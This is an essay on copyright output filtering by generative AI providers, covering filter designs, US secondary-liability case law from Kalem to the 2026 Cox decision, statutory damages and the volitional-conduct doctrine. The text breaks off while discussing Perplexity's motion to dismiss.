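# Secondary Liability and Output Filtering by Generative AI Providers

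## Output filters and the kinds of copyright liability

Generative AI services such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. Their providers block many requests on copyright grounds, including some that would break no law. One explanation is secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's infringement.

Anyone with a paint program can draw Elsa, the ice queen of Disney's film *Frozen*, and the program doesn't check what the picture shows. A paint program is a general-purpose creative tool, like a camera or a word processor, and the user makes the work with it. In February 2026, it was harder to get a picture of Elsa from Gemini, Google's AI service. *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, an article on the Disney parks news site WDWNT, describes tests of the service. Requests for Elsa,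 Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana returned an error message that cited "concerns from third-party content providers". Requests for Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck still worked.

According to Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation*, Gemini refused to draw Disney characters such as Elsa but still drew Shrek, which DreamWorks and NBCUniversal own. Copyright alone can't explain this, because both characters are under copyright. The visible difference is that Disney had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025.

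### Where a service can block

An output filter is any measure that stops a model from delivering certain content. A provider can place one at any of four points between training the model and delivering the result.

The developer can intervene earliest by training the model itself to refuse. It shows the model many requests for protected characters, each paired with a refusal, until the model refuses similar requests. This behavior is stored in the model's numerical weights, so there is no list of forbidden names to read or edit. The model can also refuse requests that no one foresaw, including lawful ones.

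Providers can also screen the prompt before the model generates anything. Software compares the user's words with a list of names, or a small classifier scores them. A milder version rewrites the prompt, so that "Elsa" becomes "a young woman with a blonde braid". OpenAI's DALL·E image generator rewrote prompts in this way by 2024. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) studied how well rewriting worked, testing five image models and one video model. It warned of "indirect anchoring", in which a description that never names a character can still produce that character. Because rewriting alone was not enough, it recommended adding negative prompts, which tell the model what to leave out of the picture. The models tested are old now, but any filter that looks only at words has the same weakness. Prompt screening can also go beyond names. Gemini refused a request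 that described a happy figure with white buttons and a black ball nose, quoted in ARY News' *Google blocks Disney-related prompts on Gemini and Nano Banana tools*.

A provider can also check the model's finished output against an index of protected works. YouTube's Content ID does this with uploaded videos, and Google pointed to Content ID when reporters asked about Disney's letter. Matching suits regurgitation, the output of text or images that closely match works in the training data, because a copied paragraph or recording has a counterpart in the index. It works poorly for a character like Elsa, because a new picture of her riding a bicycle matches no stored frame of the film.

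An output classifier is a second model that judges whether a finished image shows a given character. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) used a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, to measure how often protected characters appeared. A provider can run the same check before it delivers an image.

Someone still has to decide which characters a filter should look for. *InGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for image generators, uses a benchmark with five "controlled" characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants. The guardrail should flag requests that name one of them, and the benchmark counts it as an error if the guardrail flags a request for any other copyrighted character. The list therefore reflects a policy choice rather than the scope of copyright. A request that names Snow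 White should trigger the guardrail, for example, although the Brothers Grimm published her story in 1812 and Disney's copyright covers only what its 1937 film added.

Providers can combine these measures, and a user who gets a refusal usually can't tell which one caused it. Gemini's message about third-party providers would be the same whether a word list or an image classifier had stopped the request. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell what a company is trying to block, let alone why.

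### Who is liable for an infringing picture

US copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform and distribute it. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. A person or company can become liable in three ways.

Direct infringement means doing the copying, adapting or distributing oneself. Someone who scans a new novel and sells the copies infringes directly. The copyright owner does not have to prove knowledge or intent, so a seller who believed the book was out of copyright has still infringed.

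Contributory infringement requires intending that somebody else infringe. Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* on March 25, 2026, a copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways. One is inducement, which is active encouragement of infringement through advertising or other specific acts. The other is to show that the service is tailored to infringement, with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. For example, a shop that sells disc copiers induces infringement if it puts up a sign urging customers to duplicate rented films, but not merely because the owner knows that some customers will do so.

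A person is vicariously liable for an infringement if they profit directly from it and have the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if they do not know about the particular infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of entertainment venue owners, whom courts have held liable for infringing performances at their venues. A dance-hall owner who takes a share of the door money while the band plays unlicensed songs is in that position.

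Secondary liability consists of contributory and vicarious liability, both of which require a direct infringer. For the Elsa picture, the kind of liability Google could face therefore depends on who made it. Google can be only secondarily liable if the user made the picture, but if Google made it, the copyright owner can sue Google for direct infringement without proving intent to infringe. A separate line of cases deals with who counts as the maker.

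### Why damages count by the work

A copyright owner who wins in court can ask for the money actually lost, plus the infringer's profits. The owner can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Section 504 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code (2025) sets them at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, "as the court considers just". If the owner proves that the infringement was willful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer proves that it had no reason to know it was infringing, the minimum can drop to $200. According to the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, reckless disregard of the possibility of infringement can be enough to show willfulness. A company that changes nothing after receiving a studio's letter is therefore in a worse position than one that never received a letter.

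According to the House Report on the 1976 Copyright Act, a single infringer owes one award of statutory damages for each work, however many acts of infringement the case involves. The music companies' suit against Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers shared songs illegally, covered 10,017 works. At $150,000 each, that comes to about $1.5 billion. The jury awarded $1 billion, or roughly $100,000 a work. An appeals court vacated the award, and the Supreme Court then rejected the remaining contributory claim.

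Statutory damages are counted per work, so the millionth picture of Elsa adds no further award. But millions of users with different tastes will request a very large number of different works, and each new work that gets through the filter adds an award. Total awards for ten thousand works would ordinarily range from $7.5 million to $300 million, and could reach $1.5 billion if the infringement was willful.

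Statutory damages also reduce the value of a filter that works well but not perfectly. Suppose users make 1,000 infringing requests for Elsa, and a filter stops each one with an independent probability of 99 percent. The probability that at least one picture gets through is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent. The filter stops about 990 pictures but hardly changes the probability of an award for that work. To bring the chance of any picture getting through down to about 10 percent, it would have to stop 99.99 percent of the requests. For popular characters, then, statutory damages give providers a reason to use a filter so broad that nothing gets through, which will also block pictures that only resemble the character.

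The arithmetic somewhat overstates the danger, because the owner has to find the picture and prove the infringement, and a court may consider the actual harm when it picks a sum within the range. A provider with a serious filter can also better defend itself against a charge of willfulness. Revision Legal's *Statutory Damages Under Copyright Law* points out that section 412 of the same title withholds statutory damages from works that the owner did not register in time. Film studios routinely register their works, while many individual artists do not, so the largest sums attach to the catalogs of large companies. That is probably one reason why filters detect Elsa more reliably than the work of an illustrator with a small following.

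### What copyright leaves free

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds that an author fixed, but not ideas, facts or styles. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Annie Liang and Jay Lu, 2026) includes a short passage that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. A reader would recognize the imitation, but none of its sentences come from the book. Such a passage typically does not infringe, because the ordinary test is whether the new work is "substantially similar" to protected parts of the old one. Critics of this rule argue that style is often what buyers pay for, so a machine that imitates it cheaply can displace an author without copying a line. Defenders answer that a right over a style would give one person control over a broad area of creative work and would be very hard to define.

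The same limits apply to Elsa. Disney owns its drawing of her, with the braid, the gown and the face, but not the idea of a queen with power over ice, which Hans Christian Andersen had already used in "The Snow Queen" in 1844. Andersen's tale is in the public domain, the body of works that copyright does not cover, so anyone may copy or adapt it. The earliest versions of Mickey Mouse are also in the public domain, but later versions are not, so whether a request for "Mickey Mouse" is lawful may depend on which version the model produces.

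Fair use permits some copying of protected expression. Courts weigh several factors, including whether the new use is transformative, whether it is commercial, and whether it harms the market for the original. Parody is a familiar example. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew's rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be a fair use even though the group sold it for profit. Fair use is especially hard for filters to assess because it depends on purpose and context. The same image of Elsa might infringe on a T-shirt but be lawful in a satire of Disney, and a classifier given only the image cannot distinguish the two uses.

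Overblocking is the refusal or removal of lawful content, and underblocking is the failure to stop infringing content. Rights holders notice underblocking. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is threatening legal action against AI companies* reported in November 2026 that Axel Scheffler, the illustrator of *The Gruffalo*, had told reporters he was "seriously considering" legal action over AI images of his character. Overblocking is less visible, since the user gets no picture and may give up. It is also easy to miss in a measurement. The 2024 study that used GPT-4o as a detector noted that a generator that refuses every request would get a perfect score for avoiding protected characters, so the researchers also scored how well each picture matched the user's request.

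### Cause, incentive and remedy

Gemini's refusal to draw Elsa could be explained by secondary liability, but it could be explained equally well by the company's fear of direct liability or its wish to keep a large business partner content.

Copyright law may encourage overblocking. A provider that delivers an infringing picture may owe up to $150,000 for the work, while a provider that refuses a lawful one owes the user nothing under copyright law and loses at most some goodwill and perhaps a subscription. How much lawful material is blocked as a result depends on how accurate filters are and how easily users can switch providers.

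A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. In 1998, Congress created one for online services that store what their users upload. Its conditions include taking down infringing material when the owner notifies them. A generative AI provider might filter less under a safe harbor that required only a prompt response to complaints, and might well filter more under one that required filters.

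Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Court opinions establish what a provider risks in principle, and the records of AI lawsuits show which claims owners bring and which survive. Economic models show when a provider gains by refusing lawful requests. Repeated tests of deployed services can show whether blocking changed after a letter, a license or a ruling. For example, the Cox decision reduced the risk of contributory liability on a known date, so filters that existed only because of that risk should have loosened afterwards. These tests are the easiest evidence to misread, since companies adjust their filters without announcing it and two reporters can get different results in the same month, as WDWNT and Android Authority did with Mickey Mouse. Controlled experiments, in which researchers know beforehand which requests are lawful, can measure how often filters block lawful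 requests and how often they allow unlawful ones. Older internet services provide a longer record, which covers several changes in the liability rules and includes some measurements of what the companies then removed.

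## What the Supreme Court's cases require, from Kalem to Cox

The Copyright Act contains no rule on when one party is responsible for another's infringement. Judges made that rule case by case, in disputes over films, concerts, video recorders, file sharing, image search and internet access. Most of these disputes raised a question that a generative AI provider also faces when a studio complains, which is whether a company is liable if it knows that some customers infringe and does nothing about it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that such a company is not liable for contributory infringement. Federal appeals courts had often held the opposite for decades, and AI companies built their first output filters under the appeals courts' rule.

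### Selling a film and managing a concert

The Kalem Company, an early film studio, hired a man to read Lew Wallace's novel *Ben-Hur* and write a scenario from it. Kalem then staged and filmed the scenes without permission. It sold the films to wholesalers, and public showings followed. Kalem argued that it had only sold the films, while others put on the infringing shows.

In *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defense. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans does not make the seller an accomplice, as when a liquor dealer's customer intends an illegal resale. But Kalem had advertised its films under the novel's title, as a spectacle in sixteen scenes, and had made them especially for dramatic showings. Advertising an infringing use and making a thing especially for that use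 are still the two routes to contributory liability today. The opinion gave companies reason to be careful about their advertising, but no reason to check what buyers did with ordinary goods.

Sixty years later, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, adopted a broader rule in *Gershwin Publishing Corp. v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971). Columbia managed musicians and booked them for local concert associations that it had helped to organize. The musicians performed songs, including one by George Gershwin, without licenses. The court held Columbia liable because it knew that nobody had obtained a license and had helped to create the audience. Under the court's rule, anyone who knows of infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is a contributory infringer.

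"Materially contributes" covers much more than advertising. The Second Circuit approved an earlier decision under which an advertising agency, a radio station and a shipping firm could all be liable for knowingly helping to sell pirated records. A company that learned of infringement therefore had to stop helping or risk liability. Although the rule did not mention filters, a company that serves many thousands of customers can't stop helping only the infringers unless it can detect them.

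### The Betamax and the rule from patent law

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 because owners of its Betamax video recorder were taping the studios' programs from television. They asked for money and an order to stop Sony from making and selling the machine. Both sides surveyed Betamax owners and found that most used it mainly for time-shifting, or recording a program to watch once later and then erase. A substantial number had also built up libraries of tapes. The trial court found no proof that time-shifting had harmed the studios, but an appeals court held Sony liable anyway.

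In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The studios relied on *Kalem*. Justice John Paul Stevens answered that Kalem had supplied the infringing work, while Sony supplied only a machine and the studios broadcast the programs themselves. Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale. The studios could therefore argue only that Sony sold recorders when it should have known that some buyers would infringe, and Stevens found no precedent in copyright law for liability on that basis.

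He turned to patent law for the closest analogy. Section 271(b) of the Patent Act makes anyone who "actively induces infringement of a patent" liable. Section 271(c) makes a company liable for selling a component if it knows that the component's special purpose is to infringe a particular patent, unless the component is a "staple article", meaning an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses.

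Suppose someone holds a patent on a pump. A company that knowingly sells a valve that fits only that pump is liable under section 271(c). Selling ordinary screws does not create liability under that section, even if the seller knows some buyers are using them to build the pump. But the seller could be liable under section 271(b) if it published instructions for building the pump and urged customers to follow them.

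The exception for staple articles prevents someone with a patent on a pump from also controlling the sale of screws. Stevens had the same worry about copyright. If selling the Betamax was contributory infringement, film studios would gain control over a machine they had not invented and that had many lawful uses. The Court therefore held that selling copying equipment to the public is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Time-shifting was such a use because some copyright owners didn't object to it, and the Court held that it was fair use even when they did.

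A manufacturer in Sony's position had no reason under copyright law to build a filter. But the Court distinguished Sony from earlier defendants who had an ongoing relationship with the infringer and could control the use of the work. The operator of an online service usually has such a relationship with its users, and in Napster the courts soon considered how much that mattered.

### Napster and the duty to purge

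Napster let its users copy music from one another's computers. Its servers held an index of the names of the files users offered, but no recordings. They compared each search with the index and passed on the internet address of a computer that had the song. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, accepted a finding that up to 87 percent of the available files may have been copyrighted.

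Napster first argued that its users did not infringe, because they were sampling music before buying it or copying songs they already owned on disc. This fair use defense would have ended the case if it had succeeded, since a provider can't be secondarily liable when nobody has infringed directly, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it. The court still refused to presume that Napster knew about particular infringements just because its system made them possible, because that presumption would have conflicted with the Betamax decision. It looked for knowledge of specific files instead. According to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*, an operator contributes to infringement if it learns of specific infringing material on its system and fails to purge it.

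The record companies first had to identify the works and files, and Napster then had to block them. Napster could filter only by file name, because its servers never handled the music. Users chose the file names and often misspelled them, so a list of forbidden titles had much the same weakness as a list of forbidden words in an image generator's prompt filter.

The *Napster* rule gave services with a central index a strong reason to filter. It also gave software companies a reason to operate without one, since a company that can't see what its users copy will rarely know about specific files.

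### Grokster's evidence of intent

Grokster and StreamCast distributed free file-sharing software that passed a user's search from one user's computer to another, without using a server run by either company. More than 100 million copies of the software were in circulation, and users shared billions of files each month. A study for the film and music companies found that nearly 90 percent of the files on one network were copyrighted. The copyright owners had also notified Grokster and StreamCast of 8 million copyrighted files that people could obtain with the software.

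The Ninth Circuit nevertheless ruled for Grokster and StreamCast because their software had lawful uses and, with no central server, they had no knowledge of specific infringements at a time when they could have acted on it. The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that ruling in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005). Under the 1984 Betamax decision, a court may not infer unlawful intent merely from the sale of a product with lawful uses, but it may consider other evidence of the seller's intent. The Court then borrowed the inducement rule from section 271(b) of patent law, as it had borrowed the staple-article rule from section 271(c) in Betamax. Anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringements, however many lawful uses the product has.

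Justice David Souter's opinion relied on three kinds of evidence of intent:

- **Whom the companies courted.** Both went after former users of Napster. StreamCast advertised to them, and one of its draft advertisements asked where they had gone when "the lights went off at Napster".
- **What they did about infringement.** Neither company tried to develop a filter. StreamCast also turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of parties that it suspected of monitoring its network.
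- **How they made money.** Both sold advertising, so their income grew with use of the software, and most of that use infringed. Souter added that this evidence would not have been enough by itself.

Footnote 12 of *Grokster* limits how much the missing filters can count toward liability. If there is no other evidence of intent and the product is capable of substantial lawful uses, a court cannot find contributory infringement "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps to prevent infringement". The Court reasoned that any other rule would come too close to undoing the protection that Sony had won for the Betamax.

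*Grokster* made a filter something like insurance. A company could do without one if its advertising and internal emails showed no interest in infringement, but few large companies can be sure what every employee has written. If a lawsuit uncovered an email suggesting such an interest, a working filter would help to rebut it, and the lack of one would make the email more damaging.

The justices disagreed on how much lawful use is "substantial". The copyright owners' expert classed 75 percent of the files on Grokster's network as infringing and another 15 percent as probably infringing. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two colleagues, thought the evidence of lawful use was too thin to decide the point in the companies' favor without a trial. Justice Stephen Breyer, also joined by two colleagues, thought the remaining 10 percent was enough, since copyright owners had authorized only about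 9 percent of Betamax recordings. He also counted potential future uses.

Breyer also wanted to keep the Betamax rule as it was because it spares judges from settling technical disputes, which they are badly placed to do. In this case, the film studios told the Court that filtering file-sharing software would be easy, while Grokster and a group of computer science professors said that it would not. Two years later, the Ninth Circuit adopted a test that required judges to settle such disputes.

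### Why "simple measures" pushed hardest

Perfect 10 sold subscriptions to photographs of nude models. Other websites copied the photographs, and Google's image search displayed thumbnails of the copies and linked to the full-size versions. Amazon was a defendant because it offered Google's search results on its own site. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were probably fair use. It then considered whether Google was contributorily liable for helping people reach the full-size copies.

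The court held that the operator of a computer system can be liable if it actually knows that specific infringing material is available through the system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and continues to provide access. It reconciled this test with *Grokster*'s requirement of intent using the tort principle that a person who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain to follow is treated as intending it. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether Google was liable, because the parties still disputed whether Perfect 10's notices were adequate and whether Google had feasible ways to block the images.

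This test gave companies a stronger reason to filter than any of the Supreme Court's cases did. Under *Grokster*, a missing filter mattered only alongside other evidence of intent. Under *Amazon*, failing to act after a notice could be enough for liability by itself. The Ninth Circuit also held that the Betamax rule did not shield a company from claims over specific infringements it knew about, even if people almost always used its service lawfully.

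The copyright owner could also give the company the necessary knowledge by sending a letter. The company could then remove most of the risk by blocking the material, and it faced few legal consequences if it blocked too much.

The duty also grows as technology improves, because it covers measures that are "simple." In the same opinion, the Ninth Circuit held that Google was probably not vicariously liable, partly because it had no image-recognition technology that could compare every picture on the internet with every copyrighted one. A provider today can run a classifier on each image before delivering it, so a measure that was out of reach in 2007 can be simple now.

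The test required the owner to prove the defendant's actual knowledge of specific material, so a general complaint that users were infringing was not enough. The court also accepted a finding that the blocking measures Perfect 10 had proposed were imprecise and overbroad, but only in discussing vicarious liability. A search engine could comply by removing the link to one page. An image generator has no stored page to remove, because a new picture of Elsa doesn't exist until a user requests it. To act on a notice, it has to block a category of future requests, which may include lawful ones.

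Courts in California had to follow this test. California is home to OpenAI, Google and Disney, so it was a likely place for a dispute about an AI image.

### Cox and the end of liability for knowledge alone

The Supreme Court next took up contributory copyright infringement in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software found people sharing songs and traced them to internet addresses. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

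Cox said it escalated its response as notices about a subscriber accumulated. It warned the subscriber after the second notice, then, after more notices, cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later suspended service until the subscriber phoned and heard another warning. After 13 notices, Cox could terminate the service. Cox said this system ended 98 percent of the infringement identified to it. The music companies pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement during the claim period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. They also cited statements by employees who were frustrated by the notices and did not want to lose subscribers' payments.

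A Virginia jury awarded the music companies $1 billion in 2019 (Stohr 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, rejected the vicarious claim because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. It upheld the contributory claim, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing the recipient will use it to infringe was enough for liability. It ordered a new trial on damages, and the Supreme Court then agreed to hear only the contributory claim.

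All nine justices ruled for Cox, and six joined Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion. The Court held that only inducement or providing a service tailored to infringement proves the necessary intent. Thomas took these two categories from Ginsburg's concurrence in *Grokster* and noted that they track sections 271(b) and (c) of patent law. Cox had not promoted infringement and had discouraged it by warning, suspending and terminating subscribers, and internet access has many lawful uses. Thomas wrote that the Fourth Circuit's rule was wrong because a provider is not contributorily liable merely for knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it.

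He supported that statement with *Kalem*, the Betamax decision and footnote 12 of *Grokster*, but he quoted the footnote without its two conditions. The omission made no difference to Cox, because its service had lawful uses and it had not promoted infringement. It could matter in another case, because a lawyer who reads only the quotation in *Cox* might conclude that a missing filter is never relevant. The missing filter was relevant in *Grokster* because there was other evidence of intent, and *Cox* does not overrule that use of the evidence.

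The music companies also relied on the safe harbor that Congress created in 1998, which is open only to internet providers with a policy of terminating repeat infringers. They argued that Congress would have had no reason to protect providers that terminate infringers if providers that don't weren't liable anyway. Thomas answered that the safe harbor only adds defenses and does not create liability. Under the statute, a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbor must not count against its argument that its conduct is lawful.

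### The concurrence

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority was wrong to limit liability to two routes. The Betamax decision had said that the Copyright Act's silence did not rule out secondary liability, and *Grokster* had expressly left room for other fault-based rules from judge-made common law. She would have considered whether Cox aided and abetted infringement.

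Aiding and abetting requires an intent to help the wrongdoer succeed. Sotomayor relied on two recent Supreme Court cases. One rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the attackers' propaganda. The other rejected Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers over sales to drug cartels. But under the common law, a court can sometimes infer intent from specific knowledge. Someone who gives another person a gun, certain that they will shoot somebody with it, can be liable even without wanting the shooting to happen.

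Cox lacked that kind of knowledge. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections belonged to smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own. Cox was at most indifferent to the infringement, which is not enough for aiding and abetting.

Sotomayor's second objection was that the majority had made the 1998 safe harbor obsolete for internet providers. Congress had offered them protection from liability if they took reasonable steps against infringement, and a provider that isn't liable doesn't need that protection. At oral argument, Cox's lawyer had agreed that the safe harbor would do nothing under a rule like the majority's. Sotomayor imagined a customer who asks a store for a new connection because a more scrupulous provider has cut him off after years of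 piracy. Under the majority's rule, the store can sell him one.

Sotomayor's objection about incentives is hard to answer, and Thomas did not try. He argued instead from the statute's text that Congress can remove a reason to act without meaning to, and can write liability into the law if it wants to restore that reason. Sotomayor thought courts should not read a statute in a way that leaves part of it without effect.

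### What is left of the Amazon test

The majority opinion in *Cox* mentions neither *Gershwin* nor *Amazon*. Still, knowledge of infringement combined with insufficient action to prevent it nearly describes the *Amazon* test. The law professor Tyler Ochoa wrote in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority "seemingly rejected" the standard of knowledge plus material contribution. "Seemingly" is fair because the Court never named that standard. But the holding covers any "provider of a service" and uses the word "only", which leaves little room for a duty that arises from notice alone.

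A copyright owner might argue that *Cox* applies only to companies that merely carry traffic, and that an operator who leaves a known infringing file on its own servers does more. Napster held an index and Google held links, so either would have been a harder case than *Cox*. The argument faces a difficulty because Thomas drew a general rule from the Betamax decision and *Grokster*, neither of which was about carriers of traffic.

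Justice Sotomayor's concurrence would have preserved part of the old material-contribution claim. *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers that had filed a brief in the case, describes her as arguing for keeping the material contribution test. Her version is narrower than *Gershwin* because it requires an intent to help. Like *Amazon*, it uses the tort principle that a person who acts knowing a result is substantially certain intends that result. Under her approach, Cox was not liable because it didn't know who was infringing. An image service knows which account typed which prompt, so it could not rely on the same lack of knowledge. However, only two justices took this approach, and it is not the law.

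*Cox* also leaves open what counts as the "service" that must have substantial lawful uses. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* warned that the decision's simply stated rule may prove complex in practice, and defining the service is a likely source of difficulty. In *Grokster*, Ginsburg criticized the lower courts for not sharply distinguishing the defendants' own software from file-sharing technology in general. The same problem arises with AI. A general assistant that writes letters and draws pictures plainly has substantial lawful uses, but a separate app that offers only portraits of the user beside famous cartoon characters is more exposed to liability. If a company builds such an option into its general assistant, the copyright owner will want the court to judge the option alone, and the company will want it to judge the whole assistant.

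For contributory liability, the remaining reason to filter is mostly that a filter can serve as evidence against inducement. Thomas counted Cox's warnings and suspensions in its favor when he considered inducement, and the Court in Grokster counted the lack of filters against Grokster and StreamCast. A filter can therefore still help a provider whose advertising or internal messages a copyright owner could cite as evidence of inducement.

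### One character and a hundred notices

Suppose Disney sends a general-purpose image service 100 notices about Elsa. Each includes a picture a user generated and the prompt they used. The service adds no filter. Assume that the users are the direct infringers, that none of the pictures is fair use, and that the service has never promoted pictures of Elsa.

| Test | What Disney must prove | Effect of the notices and the missing filter | Probable result |
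|---|---|---|---|
| *Gershwin* (1971) | The service knew of the infringing activity and materially contributed to it | The notices prove knowledge, and generating the pictures is a material contribution | Liable |
| *Amazon* (2007) | The service actually knew of specific infringing material and failed to take simple measures | The notices identify specific pictures, and blocking requests for Elsa would be simple | Probably liable |
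| *Grokster* (2005), inducement | The service acted with the object of promoting infringement | The missing filter could support other evidence of intent, but there is none | Not liable |
| *Cox* (2026) | The service induced infringement or is tailored to it | Knowledge and inaction are not enough | Not liable |

The *Amazon* result is the least certain of the four. The service could argue that the notices concern pictures users have already made, and that it can't have actual knowledge of a picture nobody has requested yet. Disney would reply that after 100 notices, the next picture of Elsa is substantially certain. Before *Cox*, a provider in California had to take Disney's argument seriously, and could avoid it by adding one entry to a block list.

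The service's own conduct matters much more than the number of notices it receives. One precise notice could have been enough under *Amazon*, but 163,148 were not enough in *Cox*. If the service's marketing team had posted a picture of Elsa with the caption "make your own", Disney would have evidence of inducement. The service could then be liable even after *Cox*, and its decision to ignore the notices would become part of the proof.

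The table covers contributory infringement only. *Cox* did not change direct liability, and the Court declined to review the vicarious claim.

### From incentives to conduct

These cases establish what a company risked by not filtering at a given time and place. They support a prediction that a provider concerned only with contributory liability would filter heavily after receiving a notice in California before March 25, 2026, and could filter less after that date. They are much weaker evidence of what companies actually do.

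The defendants responded to legal risk in different ways. Napster's successors distributed software that kept them from seeing which files users copied. Cox set up a warning system but seldom went as far as terminating subscribers, so it lost the safe harbor that the law at the time offered providers that did. The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because a company that blocks a character after the copyright owner's first letter usually avoids a lawsuit. Courts mostly see companies whose efforts the owner considered inadequate.

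A ruling does not show how a company will respond to it. Sotomayor wrote that Cox was now free to abandon its policy on infringement, but she did not predict that it would. Cox might keep the policy for reasons unrelated to contributory liability.

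## Why a generator is exposed where a creative tool is not

The rule in *Cox* protects camera makers and AI providers alike, but it covers only contributory claims. A court might still find that a provider running a generator on its own computers made the infringing picture itself, or profited from infringement it could have stopped. Both risks are small for the maker of a paint program.

### A product sold once and a service with accounts

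After Sony sold a Betamax, it couldn't see what the owner taped or take the recorder back. A company that sold a paint program on a disc was in the same position. Every request to a hosted generator passes through the provider's computers. The provider can store the prompt and the picture, link them to an account, change the model for everyone overnight and close the accounts of users who break its rules. OpenAI's terms of use, quoted in National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026), forbid people to infringe anyone's rights with ChatGPT and require business customers to cover OpenAI's losses from other people's claims.

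This continuing relationship used to weaken the Betamax defense. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan let The New York Times pursue a contributory claim against OpenAI and Microsoft, partly because they, unlike Sony, had an ongoing relationship with their users. That distinction now matters little in a contributory claim, since Cox also had an ongoing relationship with its subscribers and won. It still matters for vicarious liability, which depends on the power to supervise.

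Many creative tools are no longer simple products. A designer may rent a paint program by the month and sign in to use it, but that doesn't let the company see what the designer draws. A tool starts to resemble a hosted generator when the company's own computers process the picture.

### Netcom, Cartoon Network and the person at the button

When a machine copies something automatically at a person's command, courts have to decide whether the person or the machine's owner made the copy. They look for volitional conduct, the act that makes someone the direct copier. Despite its name, this requirement has little to do with wanting to infringe. According to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), the direct infringer is whoever most proximately caused the copying of a specific item. A copy shop is a direct infringer if its staff make the copies, but not if customers run the photocopier themselves.

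The doctrine began with *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A user posted Church of Scientology texts to an online discussion group, and the computers of Netcom, an internet provider, automatically stored copies and passed them on. The federal court in Northern California held that Netcom was not a direct infringer because direct liability required "some element of volition or causation", and Netcom had only run a system that somebody else used to make a copy. The judge feared that the opposite rule would make the entire internet liable. But he let the copyright owners continue to argue that Netcom had contributed to the infringement by leaving the posts up after learning of them.

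*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) went further. Cablevision, a cable company, planned to let subscribers use their remote controls to record programs on its servers instead of on a device at home. The Second Circuit held that the subscriber, not Cablevision, made the copy. It distinguished asking an employee to make a copy from commanding a machine that makes one automatically. The court compared Cablevision to a shopkeeper who charges customers to use a photocopier, even though Cablevision had built the system and decided which channels people could record. The court left open whether a company could contribute so much to the copying that it should be directly liable even if somebody else made the copy.

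The Supreme Court has never adopted the volition requirement. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), subscribers chose broadcast television programs and Aereo's equipment automatically streamed them. The majority held, without mentioning volition, that Aereo itself was performing the programs. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, treated volition as an established requirement. According to *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026), a critique of the doctrine on the copyright law blog Copyhype, several appeals courts have since kept the requirement and read the majority's silence as acceptance.

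### The provider as a copy shop

Providers can argue that entering a prompt is like pressing a button, so the user makes any resulting copy. Perplexity, whose AI service searches the web and writes answers, makes this argument against The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, which sued it in December 2025 over answers that reproduce their articles. According to Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), the newspapers identify no act by anyone but the user between the prompt and the answer. Perplexity adds that Cablevision escaped direct liability even though its system was designed to make perfect copies, whereas its own service is designed to summarize facts. Perplexity does not seek dismissal of a separate claim that it copied articles when it collected them, and it leaves fair use, which it calls the core issue, for a later stage.

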